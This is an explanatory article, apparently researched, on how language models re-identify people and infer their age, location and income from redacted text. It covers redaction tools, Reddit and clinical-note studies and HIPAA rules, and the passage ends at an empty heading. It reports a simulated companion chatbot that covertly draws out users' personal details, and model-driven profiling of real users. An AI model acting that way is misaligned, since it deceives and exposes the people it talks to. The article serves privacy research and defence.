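# Can text anonymisation survive capable language models?

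## What redaction removes from a text and what it leaves

Text anonymisation means changing a document so that people can use it without learning whom it describes. Hospitals anonymise clinical notes before passing them to researchers, courts anonymise judgments before publishing them, and companies anonymise customer messages and chat logs. Nearly everyone does this by removing names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items, and leaving the rest of the text because that is what the reader wants.

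Patient investigators have long been able to work out, in many cases, who a redacted text is about from what remains, and redaction protected people mostly because this took hours. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, cut the hours to minutes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) paid between one and four dollars per person to have a model search the web for the owners of online profiles whose names had been removed. How much protection redaction still gives depends on what it removes and what someone can do with the rest.

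### Identifiers and the ways of hiding them

A direct identifier, such as a full name, email address or phone number, singles out a person by itself. An indirect identifier is a detail that many people share, such as a job, town or date of birth, but that helps single someone out when combined with others. In a database, each kind of detail has its own column, so the owner can at least list the risky ones. Free text has no columns, and almost any phrase might be an indirect identifier. Ochs and Habernal (2026), in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, call the list of things to remove "potentially unbounded" for this reason.

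Take an invented message to an advice service, and four common ways of treating it.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm Ruth Calder from Alder Falls. My husband lost his job when the piano factory closed, so I drive the school bus now. Our twins have just left for college. Ring me on 555-0142. |
| Redacted (deleted) | I'm from . My husband lost his job when the piano factory closed, so I drive the school bus now. Our twins have just left for college. Ring me on . |
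| Masked | I'm XXXX XXXXXX from XXXXX XXXXX. My husband lost his job when the piano factory closed, so I drive the school bus now. Our twins have just left for college. Ring me on XXXXXXXX. |
| Tagged | I'm [PERSON] from [LOCATION]. My husband lost his job when the piano factory closed, so I drive the school bus now. Our twins have just left for college. Ring me on [PHONE_NUMBER]. |
| Pseudonymised | I'm Ellen Marsh from Stonebridge. My husband lost his job when the piano factory closed, so I drive the school bus now. Our twins have just left for college. Ring me on 555-0187. |

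Deletion breaks a sentence's grammar. Masking shows where the removed text was and, in this version, how long it was. Tags also show its type, which helps a researcher who needs to know that a sentence mentions a place. People often call all three redaction. Pseudonymisation replaces the removed text with codes or invented values. Under European data protection law, the term implies that someone could restore the link to a person with further information, such as a table matching codes to names, but Ochs and Habernal note that language researchers usually keep no such table.

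De-identification and anonymisation are goals rather than techniques. De-identification means removing identifiers to meet a set standard, such as the US health privacy rule, that tolerates some remaining risk. Anonymisation in the strict sense goes further and requires that nobody could identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use.

The middle of Ruth's message is the same in every row. None of the four treatments changed the references to the husband, the piano factory, the school bus or the twins.

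### How a redaction tool finds its targets

Presidio, a free toolkit from Microsoft, is popular for anonymising text and appears in several of the attack studies. Its analyser marks spans of text and gives each one a type and a confidence score. By default, a second module then replaces each span with a tag naming its type, according to Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* documentation. The alternatives include deletion, masking, realistic substitutes, and encryption, which anyone holding the key can undo.

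The analyser is a collection of small detectors, or recognisers, of two main sorts. The simpler sort follows rules. A rule may be a list of forbidden words or a pattern of characters, sometimes with a checksum, a calculation that genuine card or bank numbers satisfy and most random digits don't. Nearby words can also affect a match's score. In a tutorial, Microsoft builds a recogniser for ZIP codes (US postal codes) from little more than the pattern "five digits". Many other numbers have five digits, so a match on its own scores only 0.01. If the word "zip" is nearby, the score rises to 0.4.

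Names and places follow no fixed pattern, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition. This uses a statistical model, trained on text in which people have marked the names, to label words by their context in a sentence. Microsoft's tutorial runs it on a line about Professor Plum in the Dining Room. The model marks "Plum" as a person and "the Dining Room" as a location, both with a score of 0.85, so the score doesn't distinguish the useful result from the unhelpful one.

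A tool of this kind can miss information that it should catch. Microsoft's *Presidio* team warns on the front page of its documentation that there is "no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information". Ochs and Habernal point to one weakness, the lack of coreference resolution, which links different mentions of the same person. If Ruth signs off as "Ruthie C.", having found "Ruth Calder" in the first line doesn't help the tool catch it.

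Redaction software can catch everything on its list and still leave personal details in the text. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists default types for names, locations, dates, phone numbers, email and web addresses, nationality or religious or political group, and many bank, passport, tax and health numbers, but not for occupation, illness or family events. That fits the software's aim, since Microsoft defines an entity as a span that can directly identify an individual. Users can add their own recognisers, and Presidio (2026) also supports detection by language models. Even so, a recogniser for job titles would find nothing in "I drive the school bus now", because the sentence contains no job title.

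A test by Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, shows how little redaction changes in practice. They generated 822 interview transcripts based on public details of real people, so that they knew who each interviewee was, and asked language models with web search to identify them. In a sample of 143 transcripts, masking with Presidio altered 0.42% of the characters. The average success rate of twelve attacking set-ups fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one set-up still named the right person in 85.3% of cases. The sample included only transcripts in which at least one attacker had identified the interviewee before masking, so the 85.3% measures how little masking helped and can't be used to estimate the share of ordinary interviewees who are exposed.

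Redaction can leave clues as small as a pronoun. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a language model short, de-identified clinical cases and asked for the patient's sex. Given one case about a man and one about a woman, the model rated the man as more likely to be male about 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Masking every word on a list of words that reveal sex or occupation reduced this only to about 74%.

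Duong and colleagues also tested false details, writing "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband" throughout. The model then gave the true sex an average probability of 0.25, but this rose to 0.77 once they told it about the swap. Changing details by a fixed rule therefore hides a fact only from someone who doesn't know the rule, whereas randomly chosen false values leave no rule to reverse.

### Four different attacks

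Attribute inference means working out a characteristic that the text does not state. From the redacted message, a reader can guess that the writer is a woman between her early forties and late fifties whose household income has recently dropped. Even without a name, these guesses can harm the writer if the reader controls something the writer needs, such as a loan or an insurance policy. They are also the usual first step towards finding the name.

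Re-identification connects the text to a particular person. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, distinguish it from attribute inference by the extra work involved. The attacker must gather the clues, narrow the candidates and then support one name with evidence. A model might be very good at guessing ages and towns and still fail at this, so a high score for attribute inference is weak evidence of how many people an attacker could name.

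Account linking shows that two accounts belong to the same person. If both accounts are anonymous, linking them does not by itself reveal a name. But if one is a professional profile under a real name, the link also identifies the owner of the other. Lermen and colleagues point out that the attack works in both directions. Someone trying to expose an account's owner starts with the account and looks for the name, while a stalker may start with the name and look for the account.

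Authorship attribution is the task of identifying who wrote a text from its style and content. The writer need not be the person the text describes. In a medical note, for example, the writer is the doctor, so removing every trace of the patient does nothing to disguise the doctor's prose. Researchers in this field have traditionally controlled for shared subject matter, since two people can write about the same topic. Lermen and colleagues instead use what people talk about as their main evidence when they link accounts.

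### Where the attacker's information comes from

The attacker's first source is the text itself, and it is the only one that redaction can change.

The second is outside data, such as newspapers, staff pages, public registers, social media, or another database that covers the same people. Ruth's message mentions a piano factory that closed. The phrase doesn't name a town, but a search for closed piano factories might return a short list of towns, and a local news story might settle which one. Ko and colleagues tested this process on search logs that AOL released in 2006 with code numbers in place of user names. They set aside logs in which people had searched for their own names, picked 40 in which people kept searching for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, and gave them to a model with web access. The model produced 10 names that the researchers could support with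 public evidence. This shows that a model can gather outside data itself, but it doesn't give a success rate for AOL users in general, because the researchers chose promising logs and had no list of real names to check the answers against.

A model can also draw on parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training and can recall without searching. Its training data may have included text about the piano factory, and also about Ruth. When Wen and Li switched off web search to measure this, three models still named 15 to 28% of the interviewees, while a fourth, GPT-4.1 Mini, named 2.8%. Those interviewees had all advertised themselves on Reddit with links to their own pages, so training data is more likely to include them than a school bus driver.

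When judging an attack, it matters where the model got its answer. If a newspaper has already printed the name, or the model saw the original document in training, a correct answer is weak evidence that redaction failed. Ochs and Habernal think many published attacks succeeded for these reasons. The distinction is less reassuring for the person identified, because real attackers can also use news reports.

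### Why weak clues add up

The classic demonstration predates language models and uses census data rather than text. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 US census figures to show that 216 million of 248 million people (87%) were probably the only ones with their combination of five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53%, and with the county it was 18%. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise on the 2000 census and got a lower figure, 63%, for the ZIP code version.

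*Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate* (Cook, 2018) uses simple arithmetic to explain why these three details identify so many people. If people live to about 78, there are 78 × 365 × 2 = 56,940 combinations of birth date and sex. An average ZIP code has about 9,330 residents. If they are spread evenly over the combinations, the chance that no other resident shares a given person's combination is (1 − 1/56,940)^9,329, or about 85%. In a ZIP code of 50,000 people, the chance falls to 42%, so larger areas protect better.

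To name someone whose details are unique, an attacker needs a second list that pairs the same details with names. Sweeney bought the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. Hospital records in circulation at the time included the last three but no names. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?* page recounts that Sweeney found the medical information of William Weld, a former governor of the state, by matching such details. The later Netflix Prize attack did much the same with film ratings.

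Free text contains the same kind of clues in a less orderly form. Suppose an attacker has worked out four things about the writer of Ruth's message, in a country of 340 million people. The frequencies in this example are invented.

| Clue | Shared by | People left | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Alder Falls | 1 in 20,000 | 17,000 | 14.3 |
| Drives a school bus | 1 in 680 | 25 | 9.4 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
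| Is in a certain age band | 1 in 10 | 1.25 | 3.3 |

No single row is nearly enough to identify someone. On these figures, half a million people drive school buses and 17,000 live in the town. Multiplying the four proportions gives one person in 272 million, so on average 1.25 people fit all four clues.

The last column gives the same calculation in bits. One bit of information halves the number of candidates, so a clue shared by 1 in n people is worth log₂(n) bits, and multiplying the fractions is equivalent to adding the bits. The four clues come to 28.0 bits. Picking one person out of 340 million takes log₂(340,000,000), or about 28.3 bits, so the attacker is about a third of a bit short. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* uses the same method and puts ZIP code, sex and birth date together at 29.7 bits, enough in principle to single out one person in the United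 States.

The figure of 1.25 is an average over all combinations this rare, some of which fit nobody and some several people. Since we know Ruth exists, we need the expected number of other people who fit, which is also about 1.25. The chance that nobody else fits is e^(−1.25), or 29%. An attacker who lists everybody who fits and picks one at random would be right about 57% of the time. If the text also reveals that Ruth has twins, and 1 in 50 women of her age and description do, the expected number of others drops to 0.025, and the probability that only Ruth fits rises to about 98%.

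All of this assumes that the clues are independent, so that knowing one doesn't change the odds of another. Real clues are usually correlated, and each must then be weighted by its frequency *among the people who remain*. If four in five school bus drivers are women, learning that this driver is a woman removes only a fifth of the candidates. The clue is worth 0.3 bits instead of 1, and the table ends at 2 people instead of 1.25. If the driver were a man, the clue would be worth 2.3 bits and the table would end at 0.5. Correlation therefore makes typical people harder to identify and unusual people easier. Sweeney found that the ZIP code 60602 in Chicago consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65, so a birth year that would be ordinary elsewhere nearly identified someone there.

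The calculation also overstates the attacker's chances, because most of the clues are guesses based on a few words. If each of the four guesses has an 80% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all four are right only 41% of the time. In the other cases, a strict filter excludes the right person, and a careless attacker may identify the wrong one.

### Precision, recall and the choice to say nothing

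Attackers can abstain, or decline to guess, when the evidence is thin, so no single success rate describes an attack properly. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. Recall is the share of all targets that the attacker correctly identifies.

Two hypothetical attackers each have 100 redacted transcripts. The first names someone for every transcript and is right 40 times, so its precision and recall are both 40%. The second names someone for only 20 transcripts and is right 18 times, which gives 90% precision and 18% recall. The first attacker identifies more than twice as many people, but whoever receives that list can't tell the 40 right names from the 60 wrong ones without checking them all. The second list is accurate enough to act on without checking. At the same rates, the second attack would yield 18,000 correct names from 100,000 transcripts, along with 2,000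 wrong ones that each attach a text to someone who didn't write it.

Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that Sweeney, in later work, put names to 241 of 579 volunteers in a public DNA project who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames and variants of first names, so precision was 97% and recall about 40%. Lermen and colleagues searched the web for 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. They identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, and abstained on 86, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 67%. These users had openly linked their accounts to LinkedIn before the researchers removed the links, so they were easier targets than people who mean to hide.

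Asking a model how confident it is in each name is a simple way to filter out most of the wrong ones. Wen and Li had their models attach a confidence label to every name. In the six strongest set-ups with web search, between 18 and 45% of all names were right, compared with between 89 and 97% of those marked as high or very high confidence.

Matching people across texts gets harder when most of them have no counterpart to find, because each person without one could be falsely matched. Lermen and colleagues studied this using old and new halves of Reddit users' comment histories. They estimate that if only one user in 10,000 had a counterpart, their attack would still find 9% of those counterparts at 90% precision. Among a million users, 100 would have a counterpart, and the attack would make 9 correct matches and one false one. The experiment contained only 5,000 users without a counterpart,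 far too few to observe a false match rate as low as one in a million, so the 9% is best read as an extrapolation. An attacker who can tolerate more mistakes, or who has reason to think the target has a counterpart, doesn't need that estimate to hold.

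## Inferring age, location and income from Reddit comments

Until 2023, research on privacy and language models dealt mostly with memorisation, in which a model repeats names or phone numbers from its training data. Developers can reduce memorisation by cleaning that data. Cleaning the data doesn't stop a model from working out where someone lives from comments it has never seen before. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models do this. The study was published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024, and later researchers have reused its prompts, list of attributes and scoring.

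To test whether memorisation explained the results, Staab and colleagues gave most of their models the first part of each of 720 longer comments and asked for the rest. The only close matches were texts found all over the web, such as jokes, a meme and the addresses of well-known sites.

### Human guesses as the answer key

The dataset, PersonalReddit, contains 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users wrote between 2012 and early 2016. The comments come from 381 subreddits (Reddit's forums) where personal details were likely to come up, such as those for parents or for particular cities or professions. The researchers looked for eight attributes: age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, education, relationship status and income.

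Two of them read the profiles and wrote down what they could infer, rating each answer from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty. Unlike the models, they could see which subreddit each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases. The main test used the 1,066 labels that the labeller was at least "quite certain" about.

The Reddit users never confirmed the labels, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a careful human guess. The researchers labelled about a quarter of the data twice, and the two labellers agreed on 222 of 246 attributes. Most of the disagreements were small, such as one labeller choosing Boston and the other Massachusetts. GPT-4 matched 92.7% of the labels that both people agreed on, so some of its apparent errors elsewhere were probably due to doubtful labels, although both people and GPT-4 could also have made the same mistake.

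The labels cover only about a quarter of the 4,160 possible facts (520 people with eight attributes each), or about two per person. The 85% accuracy therefore applies only to facts that a careful reader could work out, and an attacker with a new profile doesn't know which facts those are.

### GPT-4 against the labellers

GPT-4 did best of the nine models. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. Larger models did better than smaller ones. For example, the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%.

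The average slightly overstates GPT-4's ability because more than a quarter of the labels were for sex, which has only two possible answers and which GPT-4 got right 97.8% of the time. Without sex, the average is about 81%. The 86.2% for location is more impressive, because the model had to name a place without a list to choose from. Accuracy was lowest for income, at 62.5%, but that figure is based on only 40 labels.

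Staab and colleagues describe this as close to human performance. Since people supplied the correct answers, the fairest comparison is with the 90% agreement between the two labellers. GPT-4 came within five points of that without seeing the subreddit names, which the labellers had needed to settle 51 of the labels. It inferred many of those 51 from the text alone.

GPT-4 was also roughly 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human labelling. People took 112 hours to label the profiles, worth about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, or four cents per person. Part of its speed came from processing eight requests at once. With one request at a time, it would have been about 30 times faster than people.

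### A location without a place name

The example comments in the study are close imitations of real ones, to protect the users. In one, a commuter complains about an intersection: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment contains no named entity. A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane, and GPT-4 inferred that the location was Melbourne, the city best known for it.

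In another comment, which the researchers class as moderately difficult, the writer tells young conscripts to take a seat and ignore anyone who objects. A reader who knows the region can work out that the writer lives in Singapore. The writer addresses "ns guys", and NS is a local abbreviation for national service. Sentences end in "la" and "leh", as they often do in the colloquial English of Singapore and Malaysia. "Kaypoh", meaning a busybody, and "hawker center", a food court, also fit both countries. But the writer complains about "stompers", the contributors to Stomp, a Singapore website where readers post pictures of other people's bad manners. The writer also wishes that "we still part of malaysia", which makes no sense from someone living in Malaysia.

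The only place name is "malaysia". If a redaction tool masks it, the mentions of conscripts and stompers still point to Singapore. Named-entity recognition can't mask a dialect, which shows in the grammar and spelling of the whole comment. Local habits are just as hard to mask, because people usually describe them in ordinary nouns. Removing signs of dialect or local habits means rewriting the text.

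### What a commercial redaction tool left

Staab and colleagues then ran all the comments through a commercial tool, Microsoft's Azure Language Service, on strict settings. It masked people, types of people (such as "husband"), places, organisations, events, addresses, phone numbers, email and web addresses, dates, ages, sums of money and other numbers. It masked these even when its confidence score was only just above 0.4 out of 1. In the new prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 that asterisks stood for missing details.

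The researchers scored GPT-4 on the five attributes that the tool was supposed to remove. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, and the pattern was similar for age, income and place of birth. Their published counts imply that accuracy across all five attributes fell from 81% to 54%, so the tool eliminated about a third of GPT-4's correct answers. For the four attributes other than location, accuracy fell from 76% to about 53%.

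| What the human labeller had needed | Labels | Before redaction | After redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the fact was stated outright | 187 | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| Simple inference | 174 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| Some reasoning | 95 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| A web search | 38 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| A web search and considerable effort | 13 | 69.2% | 61.5% |

After redaction, GPT-4 did better on facts that people had only implied than on facts they had stated outright. The tool can find and mask a plain statement of someone's home town. Accuracy also fell on facts that needed a web search, because the clue was often a name, such as that of a local event. The last row covers too few answers to prove much, since the drop from 69.2% to 61.5% reflects a single answer.

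This test did not cover education, sex or relationship status. *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), by the same group, reports that GPT-4 still scored about 66% across all eight attributes after Azure's redaction. That paper mainly tests rewriting as an alternative to redaction.

### Synthetic profiles in place of real ones

Staab and colleagues kept PersonalReddit private because it contains personal facts about 520 people who never agreed to be included, so other researchers could not check the results or test defences on the same data. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) introduced a public substitute called SynthPAI. GPT-4 generated profiles of 300 fictional people, each with the eight attributes and a writing style. Models playing these people then wrote 7,823 comments in simulated Reddit threads, with instructions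 to reflect their profile strongly but not state its contents. Forty volunteers tried to tell the comments from real ones and were right 51.9% of the time, hardly better than chance.

The people in SynthPAI are invented, so their true attributes are known. Human labels matched the underlying profiles only 83% of the time before the researchers corrected them, which suggests that some of the PersonalReddit labels are wrong too. The final SynthPAI dataset keeps only the labels that match the profiles.

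GPT-4 scored 76% overall on SynthPAI's synthetic comments, and about 50% on location after Azure redacted them. All models scored about ten points lower than on real comments, so their ranking barely changed. Yukhymenko and colleagues think the scores were lower partly because real people sometimes state their age, town and income in a single post.

Synthetic comments could also make the task too easy. GPT-4 writes them using patterns it associates with, say, a 60-year-old nurse, and another model may infer the age and job because it has learned the same associations. The stable ranking is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the clues are as subtle as those in real comments.

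### Scores since 2023

GPT-4 is now an old model, and a single prompt is a crude attack. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that divides the work among four copies of a model. One plans, one collects a user's posts, one extracts personal details from ten posts at a time, and one merges the results and removes contradictions. The table compares AutoProfiler with the single prompt from 2023 on SynthPAI, and includes GPT-4's original scores on PersonalReddit.

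| Attribute | GPT-4, single prompt, real comments | GPT-4, single prompt, SynthPAI | GPT-5, single prompt, SynthPAI | GPT-5, AutoProfiler, SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.2% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 88.0% | 89.4% | 94.8% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 71.9% | 84.8% |
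| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 75.2% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 68.4% | 78.9% |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 added less than five points to the accuracy for any attribute. Reading the posts in small batches and checking the results added between 2.5 points for sex and 19.3 for occupation, so the method mattered more than the model on this data. SynthPAI may have been in GPT-5's training data, since it was public before the model's release. By contrast, a named-entity tool that Du and colleagues tried as the attacker got only 21.2% of ages and 29.5% of locations, which suggests that such tools detect little of this information.

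Results on real people are harder to score. AutoProfiler, running on GPT-4, extracted an average of 86 attributes from each of 250 very active Reddit users. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes. Of these, 98% had a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and the researchers accepted all of that group. They had no record of the users' true attributes, so they judged whether the posts supported each inference.

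The Twitter experiment has more reliable answers to check against. Du and colleagues collected tweets by academics and doctoral students, masked them with Azure's tool, and compared the inferred attributes with homepages and professional profiles. GPT-5's inferences were right 90% of the time for the academics and 91% for the students. These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many attributes the model missed. People who tweet about their research also reveal more about their work and education than most people do.

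Private conversations with chatbots reveal personal details in the same way. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), researchers removed every explicit self-disclosure from users' chat histories and gave the rest to Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. For age, a conventional classifier using simple text features scored 0.48, almost as high as the language model.

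Some companies' models now refuse to make such guesses. In 2023, Staab and colleagues got almost no refusals except from Google's models, which refused 10.7% of requests, often apparently because a comment mentioned a sensitive topic such as domestic violence. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used the older GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 often refused to guess personal attributes. An attacker can also switch to an older model, or download a model such as Llama and run it privately.

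### Right answers for bad reasons

A model can guess correctly about someone without having found any evidence. In a simulated chat from Staab and colleagues, a programmer mentions clearing snow off the driveway, and GPT-4 infers that the user might be male because men commonly do this chore. The invented user was a man, but GPT-4 would have made the same guess about a woman who wrote the same sentence.

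Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few fields from US census records and asked it to predict another. For place of birth, income and sex, it almost matched classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. Knowing which traits tend to occur together can therefore help a model guess correctly on average, so high accuracy on Reddit comments may reflect the make-up of the sample rather than anything in the text.

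A model can have high accuracy and still do no better than always guessing the most common group. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude guessed people's race from their posts with 79% accuracy, but 79% of the people were White. Claude correctly identified 96% of the White people and did little better than chance on everyone else.

The chat-log study also found that the model relied partly on stereotypes. On average, it needed 21% of a man's message history to settle on the right gender and 37% of a woman's, as would be expected if its default guess was male.

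Part of the problem is the prompt. Staab and colleagues told the model to play "a guessing game" and give its top three guesses, whether or not the comments supported them. One of the test prompts in *GraphProfiler* (2026) forbids guesses from stereotypes and lets the model answer "Unknown". Someone compiling a file on one person needs that caution, but an advertiser choosing among a million accounts doesn't, because mistakes about individuals do the advertiser little harm.

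### From attributes to a name

Krčo and colleagues measured how far correctly inferred attributes narrow the search for a person in the United States. They chose 100 census profiles, each with five attributes that together would almost certainly single the person out, and had GPT-4.1 write conversations that only hinted at those attributes. An attacker using the 2023 prompt then tried to infer the attributes from the conversations. The researchers used census statistics to calculate how likely the correct guesses were to identify the right person, and counted a probability above one in five as a success.

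The attack succeeded on 32% of the unredacted texts and, averaged over twelve redaction methods, on 28% of the redacted ones. It succeeded on 30% of the texts redacted with Presidio and 21% of those redacted with Azure. Redaction did little to hide implied attributes, but the attack failed on about two thirds of the texts even before redaction, although the researchers had picked people with rare combinations of attributes. A stronger attacker than GPT-4.1 might do better, but it would still need a list of names to match against, which the calculation doesn't account for.

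Du and colleagues used LinkedIn as that list. From 250 heavy Reddit users, they took the ten whose profiles looked most identifiable and entered the inferred attributes into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, location, occupation, education and sex narrowed the results to a single person, whose age and language also matched, although nobody confirmed the identification. One probable name is a modest result, but finding it required only a search form. Attackers can get more information by linking accounts across websites.

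Their Twitter results look far more alarming, partly because the people were easier to identify. GPT-4 named 92% of the people behind verified accounts from the attributes that AutoProfiler had inferred. These people were public figures, the prompt described them that way, and GPT-4 could draw on what it had learned about them in training. Few Reddit users are as well known.

### Harm without a name

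For many purposes, an attacker doesn't need the user's name. A fraudster who can send a private message to a Reddit account can tailor the story to a recent widower or a student in debt. A platform can tailor advertisements or prices in the same way. Of the attributes that Du and colleagues extracted from Reddit, 56.2% were sensitive rather than identifying, including health problems, relationships and family trouble. Users who revealed the most sensitive details also tended to reveal the fewest identifying ones. These users are harder to identify, but anyone who can contact the account can still exploit what they wrote. Redacting names and places would hardly help them, since they came to discuss the illness or the divorce itself.

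A chatbot's operator may already know a user's name and lack only other personal details. Staab and colleagues simulated a chatbot that poses as a friendly companion while asking questions meant to reveal users' location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were instructed not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed location correctly 60% of the time, age 50% and sex 68%. The result for sex is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing, and simulated users may be more or less careful than real ones.

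Wrong guesses can also do harm. If a lender uses a model's estimate of income, an applicant whom the model wrongly places in the lowest band loses the loan. When the model bases its estimate on a stereotype, it misjudges people who don't resemble the rest of their group.

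## De-identified medical notes

Patients have little say over what a doctor writes about them, unlike Reddit users, who choose what to post. Hospitals can pass those notes to researchers without asking the patients if they de-identify the notes first. In the United States, the privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, defines when notes count as de-identified. Once the notes meet that standard, the rule no longer restricts what the hospital does with them, including selling them.

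### The two routes of the privacy rule

The simpler route, Safe Harbor, consists of a list and a condition. The list has 18 types of identifier:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- all parts of a date except the year, and ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
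- social security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code"

The hospital must remove these details for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify the patient. HHS, the US health department, defines actual knowledge in its guidance as clear and direct knowledge.

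An invented note shows the effect.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Helen Marrow, 58, of 9 Quarry Lane, Pell Harbor, Maine. Record no. 448120. Organist at St. Brendan's. Admitted 14 March 2023 with a broken hip after a parade float rolled into the bandstand. Has Erdheim-Chester disease. Her daughter has just had triplets here. Seen by Dr. Osei. |
| After removing the listed identifiers | [NAME], 58, of [ADDRESS], Maine. Record no. [NUMBER]. Organist at [EMPLOYER]. Admitted [DATE] 2023 with a broken hip after a parade float rolled into the bandstand. Has Erdheim-Chester disease. Her daughter has just had triplets here. Seen by Dr. Osei. |

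The second version still contains a very rare disease, an occupation, a family event and an accident that a local newspaper would probably have reported. It also names the doctor, because the list doesn't cover medical staff.

Whether the accident can stay depends on what the hospital knows. HHS gives the example of a patient who had an unusually large number of babies at once. If the hospital knows that the media reported the birth, it can't treat the record as de-identified while the birth is in it. By the same reasoning, a hospital must remove Helen's accident only if it has seen the newspaper report. A hospital that runs redaction software over a million notes will have read very few of them, so it will seldom know that a note describes an event the media reported.

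HHS also says that reading about re-identification research does not give a hospital actual knowledge, because the hospital isn't expected to presume that every recipient could use the methods. A hospital does have actual knowledge if someone tells it that a particular recipient has a tool for identifying the patients. The guidance drew on a 2010 workshop, when few recipients had the skill to carry out such an attack, but anyone with a chatbot and web search can now attempt one.

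The other route, expert determination, has no fixed list. A person with suitable statistical experience must conclude, and document, that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", even using other reasonably available information. HHS sets no numerical limit. It suggests that experts ask whether a detail stays the same over time, whether it also appears in sources that give names, and how far it distinguishes one patient from others. A birth date scores high on all three, while a blood glucose reading scores low on the first two. An expert could therefore decide to replace the description of Helen's accident with "injured by a vehicle" even if nobody at the hospital had seen the newspaper. Some experts also put an end date on their approval because technology and the available outside data change.

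### Indirect identifiers in real notes

*Beyond De-Identification* (Baroud, Raithel and colleagues, 2025) counts the details that remain after this kind of redaction. Two people marked every indirect identifier they could find in 100 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a widely used research database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They considered acquaintances, relatives and medical staff as possible attackers.

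They ended up with 6,199 marked phrases, or about 62 per summary. Most were unremarkable. Ages and other expressions of time made up 65%, and mentions of hospital departments or staff another 23%. The remaining seven categories came to 772 phrases, about eight per summary:

| Category | Phrases | Example of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 273 | Adoption, or a daughter who makes medical decisions |
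| Lifestyle | 144 | Sports, diet, alcohol or drug use |
| Appearance | 132 | Scars, tattoos, height and weight |
| Circumstances | 99 | How an accident happened, or a refusal of treatment |
| Social and criminal history | 59 | Occupation, lack of insurance, time in prison |
| Other | 33 | Language, ethnicity, sexual orientation |
| Details | 32 | Missed identifiers, or descriptions of them such as "lives in a halfway house" |

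Baroud and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find these phrases in new summaries. It found 97% of the time expressions but only 23% of the 30 accidents and other circumstances in the test. Its overall recall was still 93%, because time expressions are so common. Three small chat models did worse, finding at most 47% of all the phrases. The rare categories are hard partly because there were few examples to learn from, and partly because accidents can be described in so many ways. They are also the most likely to lead a reader to a news report or a court record.

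In *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025), Scottish researchers searched for indirect identifiers on a larger scale, in about 89,000 discharge summaries from three hospitals. They split the summaries into sentences, used software to group similar ones, and read the records behind any group that looked risky. They describe indirect identifiers as rare and highly dependent on context. Baroud and colleagues found 62 per summary because they marked every reference to a time or a department, while the Scottish team was looking for details that might expose someone.

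Redaction tools can also miss identifiers that are on the list, especially in notes from a hospital they weren't trained on. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while older dictionary-based tools found 97%.

### Finding the record of a known patient

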